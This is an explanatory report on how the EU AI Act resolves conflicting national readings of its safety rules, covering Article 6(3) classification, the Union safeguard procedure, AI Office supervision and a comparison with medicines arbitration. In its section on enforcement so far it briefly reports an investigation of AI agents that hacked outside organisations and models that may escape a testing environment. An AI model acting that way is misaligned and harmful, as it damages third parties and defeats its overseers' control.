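# Resolving divergent national interpretations of AI safety rules in the EU single market

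## Why can national authorities read the same AI safety rule differently?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the same text binds all 27 member states. It bans a small number of AI practices, imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems such as tools that screen job applicants, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the makers of general-purpose models. National authorities do most of the other checking, and two of them can apply the same article to the same product and reach opposite conclusions, which leaves someone to decide whether and where the product can stay on sale.

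A split between national authorities matters more in the EU than it would between unconnected countries, because the EU is a single market, where a company that lawfully sells a product in one member state can in principle sell it in all of them. Part of that market rests on mutual recognition, meaning that a state accepts another state's approval or assessment instead of repeating it. Elsewhere, EU lawmakers harmonise by replacing differing national rules with a common one, as they did with the AI Act.

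Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, a paper with one author from the Commission's AI staff, argue that companies in effect face different rules if authorities turn identical obligations into different tests. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half of them apply the AI Act. Schrepel concludes that the strain on the single market now comes less from national rules than from the way authorities enforce them.

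### Who enforces the AI Act

The Act follows the pattern of EU product safety law, which *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) describes. Lawmakers write the essential requirements in general terms, and European standards organisations then write technical standards that fill in the detail. A provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, can follow these "harmonised standards" to gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming the system complies. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider then certifies its own product.

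Some systems need a check by a notified body before sale, chiefly certain biometric systems and AI inside products that already require certification, such as many medical devices. Notified bodies are usually private certification companies, independent of the provider, that a national authority has vetted and reported to the Commission. Their certificates are valid in every member state.

Once an AI system is on sale, responsibility passes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks such systems and can restrict or withdraw them. It can also impose fines and demand documents and, in some cases, the system's code. A country may have many such authorities. In Ireland, Lewis and colleagues counted ten agencies and departments that shared the market surveillance role for the existing product laws alone, plus nine bodies that protect fundamental rights.

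Two EU-level bodies work above or alongside the national authorities. One is the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, which supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, it also has sole charge of certain AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those within very large online platforms and search engines. Lawmakers excluded several areas from its control, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. So the AI Office will generally supervise a chatbot from the developer of the underlying model, while national authorities supervise a recruitment tool that a small Spanish firm builds on another company's model.

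The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, advises on applying the AI Act consistently. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing (Marcelin, 2026), its tasks are limited to advice and coordination, so it cannot overrule a national authority. The Commission can, through the Union safeguard procedure. For systems outside the AI Office's remit, up to 27 countries can therefore interpret what the rules require.

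### Accuracy and robustness without numbers

Article 15 of the Act leaves national authorities room to interpret. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but the article sets no numerical thresholds. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. In practice, the provider chooses a metric, measures the system, and declares the result, and an authority may later judge whether that result was appropriate.

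*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates yes-or-no items from items that need judgement in context. Whether the provider has documented its error rates is a yes-or-no item, but it takes judgement to decide whether the accuracy threshold suits the intended use and whether the robustness tests covered all the relevant scenarios. Two inspectors with the same file will seldom disagree about whether a test report exists, but they can easily disagree about whether the tests went far enough.

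In a hypothetical case, a provider sells a tool that scores CVs and declares that its scores match those of experienced recruiters nine times out of ten. One authority is satisfied because recruiters agree with each other less often than that. Another finds that the match drops to seven in ten for applicants who wrote their CVs in a second language, and concludes that the tool is not robust. The wording of Article 15 does not settle which authority is right.

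Buscemi and colleagues approach the same problem from the testers' side. An engineer who has to "assess robustness" looks for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer who reads Article 15 thinks of obligations and the state of the art, and neither can easily tell whether the other's work is adequate. They write that there is no consensus on what threshold counts as compliance in a given context for bias, robustness, accuracy or explainability, so much of the assessment will depend on expert judgement. The paper is conceptual, with two pilot cases, and does not count actual divergences between countries. Its reasoning is still convincing, because experts in different countries have different training and have worked on different cases.

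The vagueness is deliberate. A single accuracy figure could hardly suit both a diagnostic aid and an exam-marking tool, and any figure would soon be out of date. Buscemi and colleagues warn against standardising too early. Lawmakers expected the harmonised standards to supply the detail, but Lewis and colleagues doubt that the standards can supply all of it. Large companies dominate the standards committees, and the international standards bodies, whose work the European committee can draw on, address ethics and fundamental rights only in non-binding technical reports. A standard could perhaps specify how to measure the gap between two groups of job applicants without specifying how large a gap is tolerable.

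### The exemption in Article 6(3)

All of this presupposes that a system is high-risk in the first place, and there the room for judgement is wider still. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone uses that make a system high-risk, in areas such as employment, education, credit, policing and border control. Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of that category if it poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

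- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, for instance by predicting their reliability or their performance at work, can never use the exemption.

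The provider makes this judgement alone. It must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority can later ask for this documentation, reject the classification, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. Until an authority rejects the classification, the system escapes every high-risk duty, including Article 15.

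To help authorities interpret the rules consistently, the European Commission issued its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which call for a narrow reading and give dozens of examples. Several concern hiring. A tool that turns a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications into a job description is exempt, but one that works out the qualifications itself is high-risk. Tools that check bar membership numbers against official registers or organise incoming CVs into a database for recruiters to search are also exempt. A tool that searches CV databases against preset criteria and produces a shortlist is high-risk because it filters people.

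The examples help, but they leave some cases unclear. A searchable CV database that lists the closest matches first resembles both the exempt database and the shortlisting tool. The European Commission also gives two general pointers that conflict somewhat. A system needs to meet only one condition to be exempt, with no separate inquiry into whether it poses a significant risk, but authorities should interpret each condition in light of the idea that an exempt system does not materially influence the decision. An authority that looks only at the wording of the conditions will exempt more systems than one that asks about influence every time.

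The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act are not binding. The Commission notes in the opening part of the draft that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court can do so only once a case reaches it.

### Four kinds of disagreement

It helps to distinguish four kinds of disagreement that authorities might have over the CV tool, because what would settle one may not help with another.

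National authorities may disagree about what the law means. For example, two authorities may both know exactly how a recruitment tool works but disagree about whether listing the best matches first counts as evaluating candidates. Further testing would not settle this, but a court ruling or guidance that everyone accepts could.

National authorities may disagree about what the evidence shows. For example, two authorities would both act if a CV-screening tool did worse on CVs written by second-language speakers, but one trusts the provider's test on a few hundred applications and the other thinks the sample is too small. More data, or a panel of specialists looking at the same data, has a fair chance of resolving the disagreement.

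Authorities may also agree on the facts and the law but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a hiring tool misjudges some applicants more often than others. One authority tolerates this because human recruiters are biased too, and another does not. Experiments can't settle a disagreement about acceptable risk, so countries will keep applying the rule differently unless someone with the power to decide for the whole market does so.

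Finally, authorities can agree that a product must change but disagree about how urgently. One may want it off the market this week, while another would give the provider three months to repair it. Such disagreements are awkward to settle because a decision has to come before the evidence is complete, and waiting for a thorough procedure already favors the authority that is in less of a hurry.

Real disputes mix these kinds of disagreement, which are not always easy to separate. Deciding what a word like "appropriate" means in law is partly deciding how much risk to accept. Authorities may also present one kind of disagreement as another. Asking for a further study is easier to defend than admitting to a lower tolerance for risk, so some disputes that look scientific are probably about values.

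### The position in late 2026

Hardly any of this has been tested in practice, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. EU lawmakers attributed the delay mainly to the late arrival of standards and guidance and the late creation of national authorities. They also wrote that timely standards and guidance would reduce "the risk of divergent interpretation and uneven application of the rules".

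The classification guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the European Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. Consultation ran until 23 July, and adoption was planned for the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

Other parts of the Act that take effect sooner also contain open wording. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system was not built for that purpose but can readily generate such images, the ban depends on whether the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. National authorities will then have to decide what that phrase means for every such system outside the AI Office's remit.

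Not every country has an authority ready to interpret the rules. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, along with a single point of contact for the public and for other states. By March 2026, Marcelin found, the Commission's list held contact points for only eight of the 27, though other countries may have chosen an authority without completing the formalities. In Denmark, the government's bill on AI supervision lapsed with the March 2026 election. When the Act's transparency rules took effect in August, the ministry was still working out who would supervise them, as B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The chairman of the country's Data Ethics Council said that a citizen who came across an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against states that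 miss the deadline, but this would not provide them with trained staff. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes officials who worry about differing structures and limited capacity and who expect no quick solution.

The high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record of how AI authorities disagree over them. The closest available record comes from medicines, which circulate in the same single market. National agencies, each with its own staff and habits, assess many medicines under common EU law whose key tests are also open to interpretation. For some three decades, agencies that could not agree on a medicine have had to accept a binding EU decision, so many disputes are documented, with known grounds and outcomes. The comparison is limited because a medicine needs approval before sale, based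 on clinical trials, whereas most high-risk AI systems will reach the market on the provider's own assessment, and their software can change soon afterwards.

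## What does the AI Act do when national authorities disagree?

When national authorities disagree, the AI Act lets the Commission decide only after one authority has restricted an actual AI system and another authority, or the Commission itself, has objected. The Commission then decides whether the restriction was justified. No article lets authorities refer a disputed interpretation to a neutral body for a binding answer. Articles 79 to 82 set out the steps, which follow an older pattern in EU product law and rely on the 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation, the general rules for national product inspectors (consolidated version, European Union, 2024). Article 74 of the Act extends those rules to AI systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 74*). Where the EU law on a product such as a medical device already has an equivalent procedure, authorities use that procedure for the AI inside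 it.

### From a suspicion to a national ban

An authority opens an evaluation when it has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, the authority then checks the system against every requirement of the Act. The provider of a high-risk system must give the authority access to its documentation and training and test data, and must hand over source code if other tests have not settled the question. Where fundamental rights are at risk, the authority must work with the national bodies that protect them, such as an equality body.

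If the system fails the evaluation, the authority orders the operator, usually the provider, to repair it, withdraw it from sale or recall it within at most 15 working days. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, the authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before issuing such an order, and can skip this step only in urgent cases. The authority must state the exact grounds in the order and explain how the company can appeal under national law.

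An operator that obeys a national authority's order must correct the system everywhere in the EU, including in countries whose authorities saw nothing wrong with it. Many disagreements will probably end at this stage and go unrecorded. If a provider decides that changing the product is cheaper than contesting the order, the strict authority's reading takes effect in all 27 member states, and no other authority gets the chance to object.

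If the operator does not take adequate action, the authority must impose provisional measures on its own market, such as a ban, a restriction or a recall. It notifies the Commission and the other member states of the system, its origin, the alleged fault, the risk and the operator's arguments. Springlex's *Article 79 Procedure at national level for dealing with AI systems*, an online copy of the Act, lists four possible grounds: a prohibited practice, a high-risk system that does not meet the requirements, a shortcoming in the technical standards, and a breach of the transparency rules.

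### Objections, decisions and silence

Other authorities and the Commission have three months from the notification to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If any of them objects, the Union safeguard procedure begins. The Commission consults the restricting authority and the operator, evaluates the measure and decides within six months, or within 60 days for a prohibited practice. According to the European Commission's *Article 81* page, this second period also runs from the notification. An objection on the last permitted day therefore leaves the Commission three months to decide, or 30 days in a prohibited-practice case.

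| After the notification | The restricting state | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody objects in time | Keeps its measure, which counts as justified | Must take restrictive measures on their own markets without undue delay |
| Someone objects and the Commission finds the measure justified | Keeps its measure | Must take restrictive measures and report to the Commission |
| Someone objects and the Commission finds the measure unjustified | Must withdraw the measure and report to the Commission | Need do nothing |

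The first row is the silence rule, which gives a national authority considerable power. Under Article 79(8), an unopposed restriction counts as justified, and under Article 79(9) the other authorities must act as well. Paragraph 9 does not repeat the condition about objections, but the Market Surveillance Regulation supplies it by requiring other authorities to act once a measure counts as justified under the safeguard procedure. No EU body needs to have reviewed the case. Even an authority that had earlier cleared the same product must restrict it if it did not object in time.

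The rule is sensible because inspectors in a small country cannot repeat every investigation that a larger one has done, and without it a dangerous system could stay on sale in most of the EU while they tried. The weakness is that an authority may stay silent either because it studied the file and agreed or because it had nobody free to open it. While many states are still setting up their authorities, lack of staff will often be the more likely explanation. The duty to follow is also somewhat loose. The Act requires "appropriate" restrictive measures and names withdrawal as an example, so a reluctant authority might try to choose something milder.

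The Market Surveillance Regulation similarly gives more weight to findings of non-compliance than to clearances. When one authority finds a product non-compliant, authorities in other member states must presume the same, unless one of them has reached the opposite conclusion through its own investigation. A clearance creates no such presumption.

Article 81 also allows the Commission only to uphold or reject a measure. It has no express power to replace an immediate withdrawal with three months for repairs, so the procedure is poorly suited to authorities that agree on the fault but disagree about how urgently to act. If the fault lies in a harmonised standard that the provider followed, the Commission must also open the EU procedure for objections to that standard.

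Under Article 82, a national authority can order the operator of a high-risk system to remove a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, even if the system complies with the Act (Springlex, *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*). The article has no objection period and no silence rule. The Commission must evaluate every such measure, and here it can propose a different one. But it has no fixed deadline for its decision, and Article 82 does not specify what other states must do afterwards.

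An authority with a low tolerance for risk may find Article 82 attractive because it can accept that a system complies and still object to the remaining risk, without stretching the meaning of a word like "robustness". But under the Market Surveillance Regulation, a safer alternative on the market is not in itself a reason to conclude that a product presents a serious risk.

### A job-application tool in 2028

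In a hypothetical case, a small Spanish company uses another firm's language model to build a tool that ranks the applications an employer has received by how closely they match the job. The company concludes that the tool merely prepares files for a human reader, so it documents the tool as not high-risk under the Article 6(3) exemption, registers it and begins selling it in Spain, Austria and ten other countries on 10 January 2028.

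Tools on sale before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. If the company had sold its first copy in November 2027, the Austrian authority would have had to show such a change before it could enforce those duties. Recruitment software changes often, so authorities could also disagree about which changes are significant.

In February the Spanish authority asks for the company's documentation, reads it and accepts the classification. On 7 February the Austrian authority opens an evaluation under Article 80, which covers systems that providers have classified as not high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, the Austrian authority must judge the tool by the conditions of the exemption and the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines therefore have more influence in practice than their non-binding status suggests.

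On 3 March the Austrian authority sends the company its provisional view, and the company has until 17 March to reply. On 20 March the authority finds that the order of the list influences whom employers invite to interview, and that the tool is high-risk. It gives the company until 28 April to meet all the high-risk duties, and informs the Commission and the other states. Article 80 lets the authority decide how long this period is and does not cap it at 15 working days.

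The company could end the matter by treating its tool as high-risk throughout the EU, but it refuses and cites the Spanish authority's view, which has no legal force in Austria. On 2 May the Austrian authority orders the tool's withdrawal from the Austrian market and notifies the Commission and the other states, which all receive the notification that day. The company also faces a fine for missing the April deadline, and can face a second if the authority concludes that it misclassified the tool to avoid the rules.

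If nobody objects, the period ends on 2 August 2028 and the Austrian withdrawal counts as justified. The Spanish authority must then restrict a tool that it accepted in February, and so must the authorities in the other ten countries. The company loses its whole market, although no EU institution has examined whether a ranked list counts as influence. The company could argue that the Spanish review in February was an investigation that reached the opposite conclusion, which would defeat the presumption in the Market Surveillance Regulation. But the presumption applies without prejudice to the safeguard procedure, so this argument would probably fail, and the Spanish authority can protect its reading only by objecting.

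Now suppose Spain objects on 10 July. The Commission has until 2 November 2028 to decide. Until then the tool stays on sale in the other countries but off the Austrian market, because an objection does not suspend Austria's provisional measure. If the Commission sides with Austria, all 27 states must restrict the tool. If it sides with Spain, Austria must withdraw its order. Article 81 covers only the national measure, so the company would probably have to contest any fine separately in the Austrian courts.

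The Commission's draft guidelines probably favour Austria, though not decisively. A ranked list falls between their exempt and high-risk examples, but their general guidance on influence over the decision weighs against exempting it. Either way, the Commission's decision would concern only one measure against one tool. A competitor with a nearly identical product could not rely on it as a binding ruling, although national authorities would probably follow it.

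### Systems that only the AI Office supervises

The Spanish and Austrian authorities would have no such dispute if the company also made the underlying model. The EU's Digital Omnibus left Articles 79 to 82 unchanged but rewrote Article 75, which now gives the AI Office sole charge of AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and of systems built on a company's own general-purpose model. A model from another company in the same corporate group counts as the company's own.

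The exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts apply only to systems built on a company's own model. So does the exception that leaves national authorities in charge of systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and, for their regulated services, financial institutions. Recruitment tools have no exception, so the AI Office supervises a model developer's own hiring tool, while 27 national authorities supervise a rival tool that an independent company builds on the same model.

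The AI Office has exclusive authority over the provider, but it has that authority over a deployer (the organisation that uses the system) only if the deployer is the same company or part of the same group. An employer outside that group that uses the developer's hiring tool remains under its national authority. Two national authorities can still disagree about what human oversight such an employer owes its applicants, even though neither can act against the tool itself.

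A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(2a). The request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions at stake and give well-founded reasons for the suspicion. It goes through the country's single point of contact, which is a problem for a state that has not set one up. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. Any investigation that follows has no deadline. If the AI Office declines, Article 75(2a) gives the national authority no further step.

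The AI Office must also notify the authority responsible for a national market before it bans or restricts a system there, or orders its withdrawal or recall. It does not need that authority's consent, and it consults the other authorities "where appropriate".

For these systems, the amendments largely replace competing national interpretations with a single interpretation by the AI Office in Brussels. They also remove the check that 27 separate inspectors provide, because if the AI Office overlooks a fault, no national authority can restrict the system under the Act on its own initiative. The boundary between the two regimes may also cause trouble, since a provider that replaces its own model with another company's moves from supervision by the AI Office to supervision by national authorities, even if users would notice no change. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating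 AI Agents* that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, further blur the division of responsibility and could delay intervention.

### Where the procedure has gaps

A lenient decision is hard to contest because the objection procedure begins with a restriction. When the Spanish authority accepts the company's paperwork in February 2028, Austria has nothing to object to, and its authority can only create a dispute by acting against the tool in Austria. This works well enough for a product sold in many countries, since any one of 27 authorities can start a dispute, but not for a system that operates in only one, such as a tool in the national language that ranks applicants for that country's public jobs. No other authority can withdraw such a tool, because it isn't on their markets. People in that country can complain to the same authority that cleared the tool,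 and the Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a state that fails to enforce EU law, but those proceedings are slow and seldom concern a single product.

Mutual assistance between authorities does not resolve these disagreements. An authority that lacks the information to finish an investigation can request it from an authority in another state that is able to obtain it, and should receive an answer within 30 days. The receiving authority decides which information is relevant. It may refuse if the request does not show why the information is necessary, or if answering would substantially impair its own work, which an understaffed office could easily claim. If the two cannot agree on a language, each writes in its own and the recipient arranges the translation.

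An authority can also ask another to take enforcement measures, but the second authority may refuse if it considers the request contrary to the EU law in question. In the recruitment case, the Spanish authority believes that the tool lawfully falls outside the high-risk duties, so it could decline an Austrian request on that ground, and mutual assistance would not resolve the disagreement.

Joint investigations look more promising, because authorities that test a system together are less likely to disagree about the facts later. Article 74 allows national authorities and the Commission to propose them, with coordination support from the AI Office. But these investigations are voluntary, and they cover only categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states. A dispute over whether a tool is high-risk might not qualify.

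The AI Board's members can discuss a contested restriction, but Articles 79 to 82 give them no vote on it, and the Commission need not wait for their opinion. The Commission alone can decide faster than 27 member states, and it does not have to trade favours to reach a majority. But it also writes the guidelines that national authorities apply under Article 80. In the recruitment case, it would therefore be judging a dispute about the meaning of its own text, and the national authorities would have no collective say in the outcome.

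The Commission also does not have to obtain a scientific opinion. This matters little when authorities disagree about a legal question, such as the meaning of "influence", but much more when they disagree about whether a few hundred test applications show that a tool works for second-language speakers. Member states can call on the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, possibly for a fee, and the Market Surveillance Regulation allows the Commission to designate public testing facilities that work for national authorities and for the Commission itself. Using these experts and facilities is optional, and a late objection leaves the Commission three months to arrange it. In the meantime, the Commission has the restricting authority's file and the provider's reply, both prepared by the parties with the most at stake in the result.

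### Routes to the courts

The Austrian withdrawal order is a national act, so the company challenges it first in an Austrian court. That court can ask the Court of Justice of the EU how to interpret Article 6(3), and a court of last instance generally must do so if the answer is unclear. The Court's interpretation then applies in every member state. Such a ruling is the most likely way to settle the meaning of a contested phrase in the Act, but it usually takes more than a year. The tool would stay off the Austrian market during that time unless the national court suspended the order.

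A member state can challenge a Commission decision under Article 81 directly in the EU courts. Under the EU treaties, it has two months to seek annulment and need not show any particular interest, so Austria or Spain could sue, whichever had lost. The right belongs to the state, so a market surveillance authority might have to persuade its government to bring the case. Suing is harder for the company because the Commission notifies its decision to the national authority, and a company that is not the addressee normally has to prove that the decision concerns it directly and individually. A provider whose product the decision removes from 27 markets could probably prove this. Its case would start in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, and it could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. If the Commission missed its deadline, a state could sue it for failure to act,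 though Article 81 sets no consequence for a late decision.

The silence rule leaves the company worse off, because if nobody objects by 2 August 2028, there is no Commission decision to annul. The company can still challenge the Austrian order, but it may also have to contest the measures that follow in other countries, court by court, until a national court refers a question to the EU Court of Justice. A strict reading can therefore spread across the EU through the route with the least direct review.

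Companies supervised by the AI Office have a simpler legal position because only the EU courts can review the legality of its decisions, and those courts can cancel, reduce or increase its fines. A national judge who authorises an inspection may check that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the investigation is necessary. If the AI Office sees no grounds for finding non-compliance, it must close the case by formal decision. A dissatisfied member state can probably challenge that decision in court, but it has no decision to challenge when a national authority quietly accepts a provider's paperwork.

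### Whether anyone has used it yet

The procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* page. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that an authority has objected to another's restriction of an AI system, or that the Commission has decided a case under Article 81. Authorities must inform the public when they restrict a product, so there would probably be some public record of a contested ban.

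The lack of cases is little evidence of how well the procedure works, because the high-risk duties have been postponed and authorities can for now use it mainly against prohibited practices and against breaches of the transparency rules that present a risk. The most likely early test is the ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Its wording about "reasonable and adequate" safeguards is open to interpretation, and it is subject to the procedure's shortest deadlines. If an authority notified a restriction in mid-December and another objected, the Commission would have to decide by mid-February 2027.

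Enforcement so far has concerned the makers of general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises alone. Its powers over them date from 2 August 2026 and include evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The case raises the question whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, but it involves no disagreement between national authorities.

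The AI Office's role in supervising AI systems is equally new, and its detailed rules of procedure were still a draft when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) appeared on 19 November 2026. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, broadly supported the draft's rules on companies' access to the case file and on limitation periods, which cap how long the Commission has to act on a breach. It asked for stronger protection for outsiders who give the Commission information and for equal treatment over time limits in the proceedings.

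## How do medicines regulators settle a disagreement over approval?

When national agencies disagree about approving a medicine, they have 60 days to settle it among themselves. If they fail, a scientific committee gives an opinion and the European Commission makes a decision that binds every state involved. An agency can object to another agency's positive assessment only on the ground of a "potential serious risk to public health". EU lawmakers adopted this system after almost twenty years in which a European committee could only advise and national agencies kept objecting to one another's decisions.

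### Advice that no agency had to follow

In 1961, thalidomide, a sedative also prescribed for morning sickness, was found to cause severe birth defects. Many European countries then began to require approval before a medicine could go on sale, and in 1965 the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, made this a common rule. Every state had to judge medicines on their quality, safety and efficacy (whether they work). As Röttger-Wirtz (2020) explains in *Mutual Recognition and the Ever-incomplete Internal Market for Pharmaceuticals*, companies had to submit clinical studies, but the law set no concrete requirements for them, so agencies kept considerable discretion.

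In 1975 lawmakers created the first European procedure for recognising national approvals. A company with an approval in one state could ask at least five others to accept it. When an agency objected, the case went to the Committee for Proprietary Medicinal Products, whose members represented the national authorities and the Commission. The committee gave an opinion, which each agency was free to ignore.

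Companies hardly used the procedure, submitting only 41 applications in eight years. There were four cases in the first four years, and at least one state objected in each. Lawmakers relaunched it in 1983 as the multi-state procedure and cut the minimum number of additional states from five to two, but the opinions stayed advisory and every case still drew objections.

Röttger-Wirtz attributes this to a lack of trust between agencies whose rules had developed under different national conditions, and to the political sensitivity of medicines, which affect health systems and domestic industry. Incentives probably mattered too. An agency lost nothing by objecting, since it could still refuse the medicine after the committee had sided with the other state, but if it accepted a foreign assessment, it would have to answer at home for any harm.

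In 1979 the Court of Justice held in *Cassis de Dijon*, a case about a French liqueur, that states must in principle admit goods lawfully on sale elsewhere in the common market. But it allowed exceptions necessary to protect public health, and it did not require states to automatically recognise each other's approvals of medicines.

In 1987 lawmakers changed the order of the steps for biotechnological medicines and, if companies wished, for other high-technology products. The company applied to a national agency and to the committee in parallel, and the agency received the committee's opinion before making its own decision. National agencies followed the committee's opinions more often than before, although these were still not binding. Röttger-Wirtz reports the explanation that agencies had fewer established habits to defend because biotechnology was new. The timing may also have helped,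 because the committee was no longer reviewing an approval that a colleague's agency had already issued. This partial success suggests that factors other than binding force also matter, although agreement was unusually easy in this field.

### The move to binding decisions

In 1993, lawmakers created the centralised procedure for certain innovative medicines. Under this procedure, the Commission grants one approval for the whole EU after a scientific opinion, so states have no national approvals to recognise. National agencies kept responsibility for other medicines, which still account for most of the work. In 2019, they completed 332 mutual recognition procedures and 996 procedures of the later, decentralised type, whereas companies filed 84 centralised applications in 2018.

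For medicines that national agencies still approved, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/39/EEC* (1993) made the outcome of a dispute binding. A state had 90 days to recognise another state's approval or to explain in detail why the medicine might pose a risk to public health and say what would correct the defect. If the states could not agree in that time, the committee, now part of a new European medicines agency, had 90 days to give an opinion. A single decision then bound the states concerned. A state, the company or the Commission could also ask the committee to examine a medicine on which national agencies had already reached different decisions.

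Recognition became compulsory on 1 January 1998. From then on, an agency that learned another state had approved a medicine had to obtain that state's assessment and either accept the approval or start the dispute procedure.

Lawmakers kept some national differences out of the arbitration. States could still set prices, decide what their health insurance covered, and apply their own laws on contraceptives and on medicines that induce abortion. The committee never had to rule on some of the questions where national values differ most, which probably made it easier for governments to accept its authority over the scientific ones.

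The new arbitration procedure was hardly used at first, because a company that met an objection would withdraw its application from the objecting state. Giving up one market was often safer than risking a ruling that applied everywhere. The objecting agency thus kept the medicine out without having to prove its case.

In 2004, lawmakers stopped companies from ending the procedure by withdrawing from individual states. According to *Questions & answers on Article 29(4) referral procedures* (2026) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), companies can still make such withdrawals, but once an agency has raised a serious risk, the discussion continues regardless. Only a withdrawal in every country of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) stops the procedure.

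The same reform added the decentralised procedure, for medicines that no member state has yet approved. It also gave legal status to the agencies' forum for discussion. Senior officials had met informally since 1995 to resolve problems with recognition. In 2005 the coordination group, known as the CMDh, replaced those meetings. It has one representative from each member state, and the Commission takes part as an observer.

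Two decades of advisory opinions clearly failed to get national regulators to recognise each other's approvals, but the binding decision may not be the only reason recognition later improved. Over the same period, the technical requirements became more detailed, EMA's scientific committee issued extensive guidance, and the same officials met regularly. Binding arbitration also had little effect until companies could no longer avoid it.

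### The steps and their time limits

A company that wants to sell a medicine in several countries chooses one as the reference state, whose agency assesses the medicine first. The other countries, called concerned states, are asked to recognise that assessment. If the reference state has already approved the medicine, the mutual recognition procedure applies and its agency updates the existing report. If no state has approved it, the decentralised procedure applies, and the concerned states can comment while the reference state is still drafting its report. Both procedures end in separate national approvals on the same terms.

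| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Reference state | 90 days to update a report on an approved medicine, 120 days to draft one for a new application |
| Recognition | Concerned states | 90 days to accept the assessment or object |
| Negotiation | Coordination group | 60 days |
| Scientific opinion | CHMP, EMA's committee for human medicines | 60 days, not counting pauses for the company's answers |
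| Re-examination, if the company wants one | CHMP | 60 days for the company to give its reasons, then 60 for the committee |
| Decision | Commission | 15 days to draft it, and 15 more once a committee of member states has given its view |
| National approval or refusal | Reference and concerned states | 30 days |

Under Article 29 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on medicines, a state that cannot accept the assessment must give detailed reasons to the reference state, the other concerned states and the company. It can object only if the reference state's assessment is positive, whereas authorities under the AI Act can object only to a restriction. A company refused by its reference state must either challenge the refusal in that state's courts or apply again through another reference state, and it must disclose the earlier refusal.

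Only a small minority of applications reach the coordination group, where the states concerned must use their "best endeavours" to agree and the company can put its case orally or in writing. If they all agree, the reference state records the result and closes the procedure. If even one state still disagrees after 60 days, the reference state refers the matter to EMA with a statement of what the states disagree about and why. Meanwhile, states that accept the assessment may approve the medicine at the company's request, subject to the final decision.

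The CHMP, the successor to the 1975 committee, then takes over. Its chair appoints a rapporteur from the reference state and a co-rapporteur from the objecting side, so the other members can compare an analysis from each side. The reports circulate on day 20, written comments follow by day 25, and on day 30 the committee either adopts an opinion or sends the company further questions. The clock usually stops for one or two months while the company answers. If the members cannot reach consensus, they vote, and the dissenters' reasons appear in an annex to the opinion, which EMA publishes after the Commission's decision.

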